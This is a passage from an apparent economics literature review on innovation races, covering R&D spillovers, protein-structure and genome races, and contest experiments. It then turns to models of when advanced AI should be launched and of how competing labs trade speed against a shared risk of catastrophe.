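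*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) came closer to measuring business stealing directly. A firm's research can help firms that use similar technology and hurt firms that sell similar products, and these are often different firms. IBM, for example, worked on much the same technology as the chipmaker Intel but competed for customers with Apple. Bloom and colleagues used the kinds of patents firms held to measure how similar their technology was, and the markets they sold in to measure how closely they competed.

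Firms working on similar technologies might all do well simply because their field is promising, which would look like a spillover. To rule this out, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons unrelated to the science. They found both spillovers and business stealing, but the spillovers were much larger. In the main estimates, an extra dollar of research returned about 55 cents a year to society and 21 cents to the firm that paid for it.

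*Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the earlier paper's data to 2015. Spillovers were about as large as in the 1980s, but the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4. Both papers measure the return on an extra dollar of research, which is what a planner needs to know. Neither measures when discoveries were made, so they show that American companies as a group should do more research, but not whether rivalry brings discoveries earlier.

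### Too little on average, too much in one race

None of this rules out a particular race being far too fast. Suppose ten fields each spend 100 million dollars on research. In nine of them, another million would bring society 3 million in benefits. In the tenth, several labs are about to make the same discovery, and another million would bring only half a million in benefits. An extra million spread evenly over all ten fields would bring 2.75 million. The economy as a whole therefore does too little research, although the tenth field should spend less.

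Spillovers also vary from firm to firm. Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms' research has lower social returns because these firms work more often in technological niches, where fewer others can use what they learn. Spillovers could vary even more in a close race, because if a rival is about to learn the same thing, the firm's research brings the discovery and its spillovers only slightly sooner.

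Other fields attract hardly anyone. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams studied one in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). Drug companies usually file for a patent before they test a drug on patients, so longer trials leave less time on the patent when sales begin. Trials of drugs that prevent cancer or treat it early take many years, because researchers must wait to see who survives. Companies run far fewer of these trials than trials on patients with advanced cancer, and the gap is smaller among publicly funded trials. The same patent system can therefore make companies race to develop one kind of drug and neglect another, and a subsidy for all research would speed up the race as well as reduce the neglect.

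### What a rival does to an industry's pace

Researchers can't observe how an industry would have developed without one of its firms, but they can check whether firms react to each other. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson did this using ten large drug companies' internal records of spending on individual research programmes. If the companies were racing, one company's spending on a disease should have risen when a rival's did. After Cockburn and Henderson accounted for events that affected all the companies, such as a scientific advance that opened up a new line of research, the companies' spending was only weakly related. A company's own research was also more productive when its rivals' research was going well, which suggests that companies benefited from each other's research through spillovers.

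On the first question, there is little sign that rivalry determined how quickly these companies discovered drugs. But a lack of reactions is weak evidence against racing. The firms in Loury's model never react to each other, so they would show no sign of racing on this test, yet with full capture the two labs in the earlier example spent three times what a planner would.

The other approach is to estimate a model of the industry and then remove a firm from it. Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon did this for makers of computer processors in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011). In their model, Intel and its smaller rival AMD choose prices and research spending, while customers decide whether to replace their computers now or wait for better ones. Without AMD, processor quality would have improved 4.2 percent faster, so an advance that took twelve months would have taken about eleven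 and a half.

Competition from AMD slightly delayed innovation in processors because they last for years, and a monopolist that has already sold one to everybody can sell more only by making a better one. A monopolist can also charge more for each improvement than a firm with a rival can. Buyers did not lose from the competition, though, because higher prices without AMD would have cost them about 12 billion dollars a year.

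Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) examines why established makers of hard disk drives were slower than newcomers to adopt a new generation of smaller drives. Established firms stood to lose sales of their old drives, which is Arrow's replacement effect, but they could also gain by moving before newcomers did. Igami separates these motives with a model and industry data from 1981 to 1998. He finds that the risk of losing old sales explains at least 57 percent of the gap in adoption between established firms and newcomers, even though the motive to preempt was strong and established firms could innovate more cheaply.

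Both models use simulation and address only the first question. Nobody observed Intel without AMD, so the 4.2 percent depends on how well the model describes customers' patience and the firms' foresight. A difference that small could change sign under other assumptions. Both industries are also poor guides to a race for a single prize, because they made a long series of improvements, and a firm that was late with one could still compete in the next.

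Josh Lerner, in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997), followed disk drive makers from 1971 to 1988 and found that those trailing the leader were the most likely to innovate. Models in which a small lead makes the rival quit predict the opposite, though a follower may improve faster partly because it can copy.

In *Does Winning a Patent Race Lead to More Follow-On Innovation?* (2020), Neil Thompson and Jeffrey Kuhn used patent records to find close races, in which firms applied for patents on the same invention at nearly the same time. Such races were common, especially in information technology, and the winners later did more research in the same area than the losers. Winning may therefore be worth more to a firm than the patent alone.

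### Contested proteins

The most detailed evidence on all three questions comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a protein's shape, a team usually grows the protein into crystals, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. It then deposits the model in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which checks how detailed the data are and how well the model fits them. These checks score how carefully the team worked separately from how important its topic was, which nobody can do in most sciences.

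In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test a theory in which researchers publish early for fear of losing credit, as in the earlier models, but also choose which projects to start. Important proteins attract more teams, so the theory predicts that scientists will rush the most important work the most.

They tested this on 20,434 protein structures. They rated each protein's potential by predicting how often other papers would cite its structure, using only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as the species it came from and how many papers already mentioned it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the low-potential structures were in a race, meaning that separate teams were solving the same or nearly the same protein at the same time. The share was almost 4 percentage points higher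 for high-potential structures. Teams also finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap could arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Allowing for protein size reduced the gap by only about a tenth, and the gap remained when they compared projects by the same lead researcher. Their best test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four fifths for other labs, so they had less reason to care about being first. Any extra difficulty in solving important proteins would affect them too.

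The table, worked out from Hill and Stein's estimates, shows how high-potential structures differed from low-potential ones within each kind of lab.

| | Time from X-ray data to deposit | Quality, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| University and company labs | 2.5 months shorter | 0.65 lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months longer | 0.26 lower |
| Difference, attributed to competition | 4.3 months shorter | 0.39 lower |

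Structural-genomics groups were about a year faster overall, largely because they rarely waited to write a paper, so the comparison has to be between differences. If these groups also cared somewhat about being first, the true effect of competition on quality is larger than 0.39.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. They told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned slightly fewer checks. In a wider survey, about 8,200 researchers in ten fields, including structural biology, answered the same questions, and in every field those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner. The projects were imaginary, and only about one in ten of the scientists invited replied, but the results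 are consistent with the archive data.

Competition brings protein structures earlier, by around four months for the important ones, but this estimate covers only the last stage of the work. The archive does not record how long teams spent growing their crystals, which is often the hardest part. A race might speed that up by much more, or discourage some teams from trying.

Whether four months earlier is too early depends on how soon a better structure appears and what the structure is used for. Other teams often solve a poor structure again, which closes about three quarters of the quality gap, but the better version takes an average of 3.1 years to appear. A biologist who wants to know roughly what a protein does can use a blurry structure, and so gains four months. Designing a drug needs more detail, and over a third of the structures from university and company labs were too blurry by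 one common standard. Rushing may therefore have made some drug designers wait about three years for a usable structure instead of four months.

Hill and Stein use the structural-genomics groups as a proxy for a social planner, because these groups care about knowledge and not about who produces it. By that benchmark, structures come out too early. The proxy is imperfect because a planner would also value having a structure sooner, and scientists who are indifferent to winning may not give speed the right weight.

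On the third question, Hill and Stein estimate the cost of repeated work. A team that improves a structure usually has to grow new crystals and start almost from scratch. At about 120,000 dollars per structure, repeated work has cost between 2.3 and 6.6 billion dollars since the archive opened in 1971, depending on what counts as a repeat. With other estimates of the cost per structure, the range is 1.5 to 8.8 billion. Some of this cost is probably not due to racing, since later teams had better equipment and may have wanted a sharper picture anyway. Hill and Stein also note that the figure is too high if the first structure makes the second one cheaper. They do not conclude that science needs less competition overall, because they did not measure how much harder scientists work when they have rivals.

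In the early days of structural biology, a custom limited races between teams. A team that announced it had crystallised a protein could usually expect others not to work on that protein while it worked out the structure. Teams still competed to crystallise the protein, the uncertain stage where a second team makes success more likely, but stopped once only careful work remained. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

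The penalty for losing one of these races is smaller than most models assume. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that winners get more attention, but losing teams are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Scientists therefore rush even though the loser keeps much of the credit. This matters because in both Doraszelski's and Whitmeyer's models, a large enough reward for the loser makes a race too slow.

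### The human genome, 1990 to 2003

The public Human Genome Project, the earlier example of a leader responding to a challenger, started in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a private company, soon named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the genome in three years. That autumn the public project moved its completion date up to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to the spring of 2000. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000 and published them in February 2001. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003.

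Most accounts credit Celera with the public project finishing two years early, but the gap between the planned and actual dates cannot measure the effect of competition. The public project did change its plans within months of the announcement, which supports those accounts. But there was no similar project without a rival to compare it with. Much faster sequencing machines came on the market in 1998, and both sides bought them. The public project might have finished well before 2005 with those machines alone. The 2005 date was also set in 1990, when nobody knew how quickly the technology would improve. Celera was not an independent effort either, because it used data that the public project released as it went along.

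If Celera did bring the genome forward by two years, the gain was worth about a tenth of the genome's value, at a discount rate of 5 percent. Nobody has measured that value, so we don't know whether the gain justified the cost of a second project.

A race can bring a discovery earlier and still delay what others do with it. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera, the private competitor, sequenced first with genes that the public project had already released. Celera restricted the use of its data for up to two years, until the public project had sequenced the same genes. Research and product development on Celera's genes were 20 to 30 percent lower as a result.

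### Races in the laboratory

Experimenters can run the same race with and without a rival, which nobody can do with the genome. They also set the value of the prize to society, so they can calculate what a planner would choose. Mark Isaac and Stanley Reynolds ran one of the first such experiments, in *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model* (1988). Volunteers played firms that paid for a chance of making a discovery. When there were more rivals, each player spent less but the group spent more, as in Loury's model once there are at least two firms. Players also spent less when the winner kept less of the discovery's value. So in this setting, adding rivals made a discovery more likely, and reducing the winner's share had the opposite effect.

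A larger group of experiments uses an even simpler game. Loury's race becomes a lottery if firms do not discount the future and each dollar adds the same amount to a firm's chance of success at any moment. A player's chance of winning is then its share of total spending. With two players and a prize of 100 dollars, each should spend 25 dollars. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013), Roman Sheremeta collected 30 such experiments and found that players typically spent 72 percent more than they should, which would be 43 dollars each in this example.

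Players seem to value winning for its own sake, since many will pay something to win a prize worth nothing. If managers and scientists do too, competitors in real races spend more than the models predict. But a company risking its own money over several years may be more careful than a volunteer with a few minutes and a small stake. The games also include no benefit to society from an earlier discovery, so they bear on the third question but not the first two.

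Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex measured haste directly in a game that resembles research (*Competition for Novelty Reduces Information Sampling in a Research Game*, 2019). Players uncovered evidence gradually and could guess the answer at any time. Those who had a competitor guessed on less evidence and were wrong more often. The experimenters assigned competitors at random, so harder problems cannot explain this result, though they might explain the one for proteins.

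Experiments also support the opposite prediction, that firms wait when they can learn from each other. In *Bandits in the Lab* (2021), Johannes Hoelzemann and Nicolas Klein had players choose between the safe and risky options from the model by Keller, Rady and Cripps. Players experimented less when they could rely on others to experiment. They switched back and forth between the options, and sometimes one player carried on alone while the others watched, whereas the simplest theory predicts that players stop at a single level of optimism about the risky option.

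## When a social planner would want advanced AI to arrive

In the previous examples, the planner weighed the benefit of an earlier discovery against the cost of research. With advanced AI, the cost of research matters much less, because the technology could make people far richer and healthier or kill everyone. Writers therefore ask how much risk of catastrophe a planner should accept, and how long to wait for that risk to fall. Nobody has measured the risk or how fast it is falling, so the numbers they use are illustrative.

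### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

State risk is danger that accrues for as long as a technology of a given level exists. Step risk is danger that accrues with each advance to a new level. Nuclear weapons pose a state risk every year that countries keep them, and training an AI model whose properties nobody yet knows is a step risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts both into one hazard rate for use in a model of racing labs:

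$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $F$ is the capability of the best AI, $\dot F$ is how fast it advances, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. $h$ is the state risk, and $k$ is the step risk per unit of progress. A pause in capability research ends the step risk. The state risk from the capability already reached continues, and falls only as safety knowledge grows.

Suppose one more advance would permanently end all danger if it went well, but attempting it today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone (the step risk). The table shows humanity's chance of survival depending on how long it waits before attempting the advance. "Learning" means that safety research halves the step risk every five years, and "state risk" means that humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction each year until the advance.

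| Wait | Learning, no state risk | State risk, no learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 percent | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 5 years | 90 percent | 76 percent | 86 percent |
| 10 years | 95 percent | 72 percent | 86 percent |
| 20 years | 99 percent | 65 percent | 81 percent |

With both, the best wait is about eight years. By then the chance that the advance goes well is rising by only 1 percent a year, just enough to offset the yearly danger. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) credits this rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

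Learning doesn't always make delay worthwhile. Gan points out that if all the danger is state risk, and that risk is the same at every level of capability, going slower only adds months of exposure, because safety researchers learn just as much by any given date whether AI advances quickly or slowly. Delay helps when it lets them learn more before AI reaches the most dangerous levels or steps.

### Growth against survival

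Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma* (published in 2024), considers a planner who can use AI to make the economy grow faster, at some risk of extinction. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction $g$ and kills everyone with probability $\delta$. Let $v(c)$ be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for a person who consumes $c$. The planner keeps using AI while the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life, and stops when

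$$v(c^*)=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

In the United States, a year of life is worth about 250,000 dollars and yearly consumption is about 40,000 dollars per person, so $v$ is about 6. Jones sets $g$ at 10 percent, five times the usual American growth rate. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the planner continues until $v$ reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, the stopping point is 5, and the planner never starts because $v$ is already above that.

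How long it takes $v$ to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and $v$ reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today. That takes 40 years of AI-driven growth, with a one in three chance of extinction. When $\gamma$ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

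The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when $\gamma$ is above 1. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the average American's well-being today is 6 units, the ceiling is 7. Even infinite consumption would raise well-being by only a sixth, which is a poor reason to risk losing all of it.

Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up". The model also treats all the growth and danger as happening at once, so it can determine how far to go with AI but not when. In a fuller version, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, and Jones calculates the largest risk a planner should accept. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The planner counts the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born today.

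| $\gamma$ | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 percent | 93 percent | 57 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 | 4.9 percent | 7.1 percent | 29 percent | 30 percent |
| 3 | 1.9 percent | 2.6 percent | 27 percent | 27 percent |

If AI also makes people live longer, the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter even when $\gamma$ is 3. The value of longer life isn't capped the way the value of consumption is. With $\gamma$ at 2, halving the death rate makes the future worth a third more to the planner, while infinite consumption alone adds less than a tenth to the value that ordinary growth would provide.

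Jones leaves out the option of waiting for the risk to fall, though he says waiting may be best. Houlden (2024) extended the model to let safety improve during a pause, and found in his corrected calculations that a pause is best in some cases. If the risk started at 20 percent and fell by a tenth each year, Jones's figures with $\gamma$ at 2 and infinite consumption imply that the planner would adopt AI after about 25 years, or after about 13 if AI also halved the death rate.

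### Waiting to learn how much harm AI does

A planner may also be unsure whether the technology is dangerous at all. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies when each sector of the economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. The longer the world goes without a disaster, the safer the technology looks. The technology already exists in their model, so their results concern when to adopt it.

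Acemoglu and Lensman derive the greatest damage at which a sector should still adopt. If a sector's output with the new technology is 1, a simplified version of the threshold is

$$L=1+(r-g_N)\left[\frac{1-y}{\mu\lambda\eta}-\frac{y}{r-g_O}\right].$$

Here $y$ is the sector's output with the old technology, $r$ is the discount rate, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The planner assigns probability $\mu$ to the new technology being dangerous. If it is, a disaster occurs at a rate of $\lambda$ a year, and with probability $\eta$ the sector then cannot return to the old technology. If the sector can always return, $\eta$ is zero and there is no reason to wait.

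Suppose the new technology is 25 percent more productive than the old one today and improves by 3 percent a year, while the old one improves by 1 percent. The discount rate is 5 percent, $\mu$ and $\eta$ are both one half, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The planner would allow the new technology today only in sectors where a disaster would cost less than 76 percent of output. This limit rises to 119 percent after ten years without a disaster and to 229 percent after twenty. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up, a pattern Acemoglu and Lensman find to be typical.

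If the new technology improves by 4 percent a year instead, the limit after twenty years is only 183 percent. A faster-growing technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the planner holds the riskiest sectors back for longer. Firms that don't pay for all the damage they cause adopt the technology too widely. A single rule for every sector helps but generally cannot fix this completely, because sectors differ in how much harm they could do.

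In this example the planner learns just by waiting. If people can learn about harm only by using AI, they would learn nothing from a complete pause. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them.

### Passing through the dangerous period faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) that faster growth can make humanity more likely to survive in the long run, and he and Philip Trammell developed the argument further in 2024. According to Bostrom's summary of the 2020 paper, we may live in a "time of perils", when people know enough to build technologies that could destroy civilisation but are not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth would shorten this period.

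Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent a year while average income is between two and four times today's level, and negligible before and after. At 2 percent growth, the dangerous period starts in 35 years and lasts 35 years, with a 16 percent chance of catastrophe overall. At 4 percent growth, it starts in 17 years and lasts 17 years, with an 8 percent chance. A world growing at 4 percent faces more risk over the next three decades but is more likely to survive overall.

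The danger will end only if people spend more on safety as they get richer, and Jones's model suggests why they might. When $\gamma$ is 2, doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to 13, so a richer society would give up a larger share of its income to avoid the same danger.

The argument is strongest for state risk. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the state risk, but humanity still takes every step, so the step risk doesn't change. If safety research takes a fixed number of years regardless of the economy, faster growth means humanity reaches each dangerous step knowing less about safety. Accelerating AI alone might also raise the danger without first making people much richer. The case for faster economic growth therefore doesn't automatically support a faster AI race.

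### The lives that delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom argues that advanced AI could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares developing it to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people now alive, who have an average of 40 years left to live. If AI gave them all the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it immediately would then give them longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33 percent.

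Those limits assume a choice between now and never. When safety research can lower the risk, the planner compares the risk that another year's research would remove with the deaths that would happen in that year. Let $m_0$ be the death rate today, $m_1$ the death rate after a successful launch and $\beta$ the rate at which the risk falls. The planner should launch once the risk is down to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+\beta}.$$

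If $m_0$ is 2.5 percent a year and the risk falls by a tenth each year, the planner launches when the risk is about 19 percent. The table gives the best waiting times in Bostrom's basic model, which has no discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5 percent | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10 percent | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
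| 50 percent | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A social planner would wait longest when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate or slow pace. If safety improves quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

Bostrom also separates the date when developers can first build advanced AI from the date when they launch it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In one of his cases, the technology would arrive in five years, and a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk. If the planner cannot change the arrival date, the planner should launch about nine months after the technology arrives. A planner who could speed up the research would want the technology immediately and would launch it after 1.3 years of study. If the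 risk today is 80 percent, the planner does not want the technology sooner and waits 2.2 years after it arrives to launch it.

So even if a race brings the technology no earlier than this planner wants, it could still be harmful if it prevents the pause before launch. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but adds that a real pause could go wrong in many ways. For example, development could move to less cooperative countries, or computing power could build up during the pause and make progress more abrupt when it resumes.

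Instead of fixing a launch date, a planner can run safety tests, launch if they go well, and keep working if they don't. In one of Bostrom's cases, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 percent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years.

### Why planners choose different dates

The next table applies several benchmarks to the same technology. The rows for people now alive are Bostrom's results. The rows for all generations use Jones's figures, with $\gamma = 2$ and infinite consumption after launch, and assume that the risk falls over time. The last two rows are for a planner who cares only whether humanity survives and faces a yearly danger $d$ of extinction from other causes until AI removes it. This planner launches when the risk of launching has fallen to $d/(d+\beta)$, as in the example of state and step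 risk.

| What the planner counts | 5 percent risk, falling 10 percent a year | 20 percent risk, falling 10 percent | 50 percent risk, falling 10 percent | 20 percent risk, falling 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, no discounting | No wait | 8 months | 9 years | 2.6 years |
| People now alive, 3 percent discount rate | No wait | 2.6 years | 11 years | 2.6 years |
| All generations, AI halves the death rate | No wait | 13 years | 22 years | 4.4 years |
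| All generations, no change in the death rate | 9 years | 25 years | 36 years | 5.8 years |
| Survival of humanity, other dangers 1 percent a year | No wait | 8 years | 17 years | 3.8 years |
| Survival of humanity, other dangers 0.1 percent a year | 16 years | 29 years | 38 years | 7.1 years |

Much of the disagreement is about whose lives count. For people now alive, each year of delay carries a 2.5 percent chance of dying before AI can help. Humanity as a whole loses far less by waiting, because new people replace those who die, but it loses all its future generations if the launch causes extinction. The case for an early date is that the people who would die during a delay are real and have as much claim to be saved as anyone else, while the case for a later date is that extinction would take away everyone's future, including the centuries that some people would have lived after a safer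 launch. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view.

People now alive also disagree, partly because the old and the sick have less time to wait. In Jones's model with $\gamma$ at 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the average American would rather not use AI at all, while someone who consumes half as much would gain from using it. His planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people think extinction is worse, so they would accept less risk.

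The discount rate has no consistent effect. In Bostrom's basic model, discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the extra centuries of life. If life after AI is also much better than life today, discounting can shorten the wait, because an impatient planner wants the better life soon. In Jones's model, with $\gamma$ at 2 and infinite consumption, lowering the discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent when AI doesn't change the death rate, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent when AI halves the death rate.

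The size of the risk has a more predictable effect. If the risk is 5 percent, launching at once is best under four of the six benchmarks. If it is 50 percent, waiting at least nine years is best under all six. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about whether AI is coming too early because one thinks the risk is small and the other thinks it is large.

The rate at which safety improves affects both how long a planner would wait and how much the benchmarks disagree. If a 20 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, the benchmarks give waits from 8 months to 29 years. If it falls by half each year, the waits range from 2.6 to 7.1 years. Faster safety progress lengthens the shortest wait because each year of delay removes more risk, and it shortens the longest wait because AI becomes safe enough much sooner.

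## Races in which every lab's speed raises a shared risk of disaster

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the first formal model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, but the fewer precautions the winner takes, the higher the risk of a disaster that harms every team.

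A race like this can be too fast even if no lab gains at a rival's expense. Suppose three labs each have 300 billion dollars at stake, and a disaster would destroy all of it. One lab could earn an extra 4 billion by hurrying, which would add one percentage point to the risk of disaster. The extra risk costs that lab an expected 3 billion, so it hurries. But it also costs each of the other two labs 3 billion, so the three together lose 5 billion. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. If the lab took the 4 billion from its rivals, business stealing would add to the loss.

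A worse disaster does not necessarily make the labs more careful. Suppose the first lab to deploy an advanced system earns 100 billion and the second earns 20 billion if no disaster occurs, and the first deployment has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster whoever makes it. Going first is then worth 72 billion more than going second, whether a disaster would cost each lab 1 billion or 1 trillion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this argument about the timing of deployment. Each lab faces the same expected loss from a disaster whether it goes first or second, so the loss does not affect the comparison. The size of the loss would matter if a lab could make the first deployment safer by waiting.

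### Dividing a fixed pool between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. They find that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed and AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

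A simplified version shows why. Suppose the winner earns 100 billion dollars if its AGI is safe, and every lab loses 100 billion if it is not. The chance that a lab's AGI causes a disaster equals the share of resources the lab spends on speed. If every lab spent everything on speed, the hazard rate for reaching AGI would be 1 a year, meaning an average wait of one year. Spending less on speed lowers the rate in proportion. The discount rate is 5 percent a year.

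| Number of labs sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and risk of disaster | Expected wait for AGI | Average value of AGI to each lab, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 percent | 8.6 years | 77 |
| 2 | 21 percent | 4.7 years | 18 |
| 3 | 25 percent | 4.0 years | 0 |
| 4 | 27 percent | 3.7 years | −8 |
| 5 | 28 percent | 3.6 years | −13 |

A lab with the whole pool gains only an earlier prize by working faster. A lab with half the pool already has an even chance of winning, so part of its gain is getting sooner a prize it would have won anyway. A lab with a fifth of the pool will probably lose, so most of its gain comes from taking the prize from another lab.

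The critical market size here is three labs. With fewer, each lab expects to gain when somebody reaches AGI, but with more, each expects to lose and still races. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. With four labs, a lab that stays in the race expects to lose 7 billion in today's money. If it dropped out, the other three would carry on, and it would expect to lose 20 billion. All four would be better off if none of them built AGI.

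This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the technology while investing heavily in it. It also gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone can raise their profits.

When every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the risk of disaster falls if the number of firms is below the critical market size and rises if it is above. In the example, doubling each lab's resources halves the wait for AGI whether there are two labs or four. The risk falls slightly with two labs (from 21.4 to 20.8 percent) and rises slightly with four (from 26.8 to 27.0 percent). With two labs, each expects to gain from the race, and more resources bring that gain sooner, so each has more to lose by being careless. With four, each expects a loss, which more resources also bring sooner, so carelessness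 puts less at stake.

Limiting computing power can therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both speed and safety. In the example, merging the four labs into two would reduce the risk from 27 to 21 percent and delay AGI by about a year.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can improve welfare. Suppose a government funds a fifth lab, alongside the four private ones, with a hazard of 0.1 a year and no chance of causing a disaster. The overall risk falls from 27 to 19 percent, even though AGI arrives about a year sooner. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the chance that the public lab wins. The private labs also become slightly more careful, because staying in the race is less bad when it is more likely to end safely. If there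 were only two private labs, they would hurry slightly more, because the public lab might win a prize worth having.

### When the most careless lab sets the risk

A year earlier, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), by one of the same economists, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of labs. In its model, each lab decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the competition that follows, but if the least restricted system passes some unknown threshold, everyone suffers a disaster.

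A lab that is more careful than its most careless rival gives up power without making anyone safer. In equilibrium all the labs therefore choose the same restrictions, even if some fear disaster much more than others. How loose the restrictions are depends only on the lab that most wants to win. Let $w$ be the value of winning to that lab, divided by what it would lose in a disaster, and let $\alpha$ measure how decisive an advantage in power is. In the safest equilibrium,

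$$\alpha\,\frac{w(N-1)}{N(N+w)}=\varepsilon,$$

where $N$ is the number of labs and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when the labs loosen their restrictions by 1 percent. The left side is zero for a single lab, so it takes no risk at all.

Suppose the benefit of winning is half the harm from a disaster, each lab's chance of winning is proportional to its power, and the chance of survival at power $x$ is $e^{-x}$. The risk of disaster is then 9.5 percent with two labs, 7.0 percent with five and 4.2 percent with ten. The risk falls because, with more competitors, a small increase in power is less likely to decide the winner but adds just as much danger. Polborn concludes that the risk is highest with two rivals if the benefit of winning is relatively small, which with these formulas means no larger than the harm from a disaster. If the benefit is five times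 the harm, the risk is higher with three or four labs than with two.

The two models differ on how much danger one lab among many adds. In the fixed-pool example, a small lab's carelessness matters only if that lab wins, which is unlikely. In Polborn's model, any lab can cause the disaster, however small its chance of winning. Polborn's model seems closer to an industry in which several labs have powerful AI models in use at once, although each additional lab in such an industry might also be another source of danger.

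### How much delay a lab will accept

Gan compares the sizes of business stealing and the hazard externality in a model that includes both. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months and is divided among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the lab chooses a constant share for capability research. The danger combines the state risk and step risk described in the previous section.

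Let $H(x)$ be the total hazard over the takeoff period if every lab puts a share $x$ of its computing power into capability research, and let $T(x)$ be the length of the period. Lab $n$'s payoff is

$$U_n=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^{N}H(x_m)\Big)\,e^{-rT(x_n)}\,(B+\Pi p_n).$$

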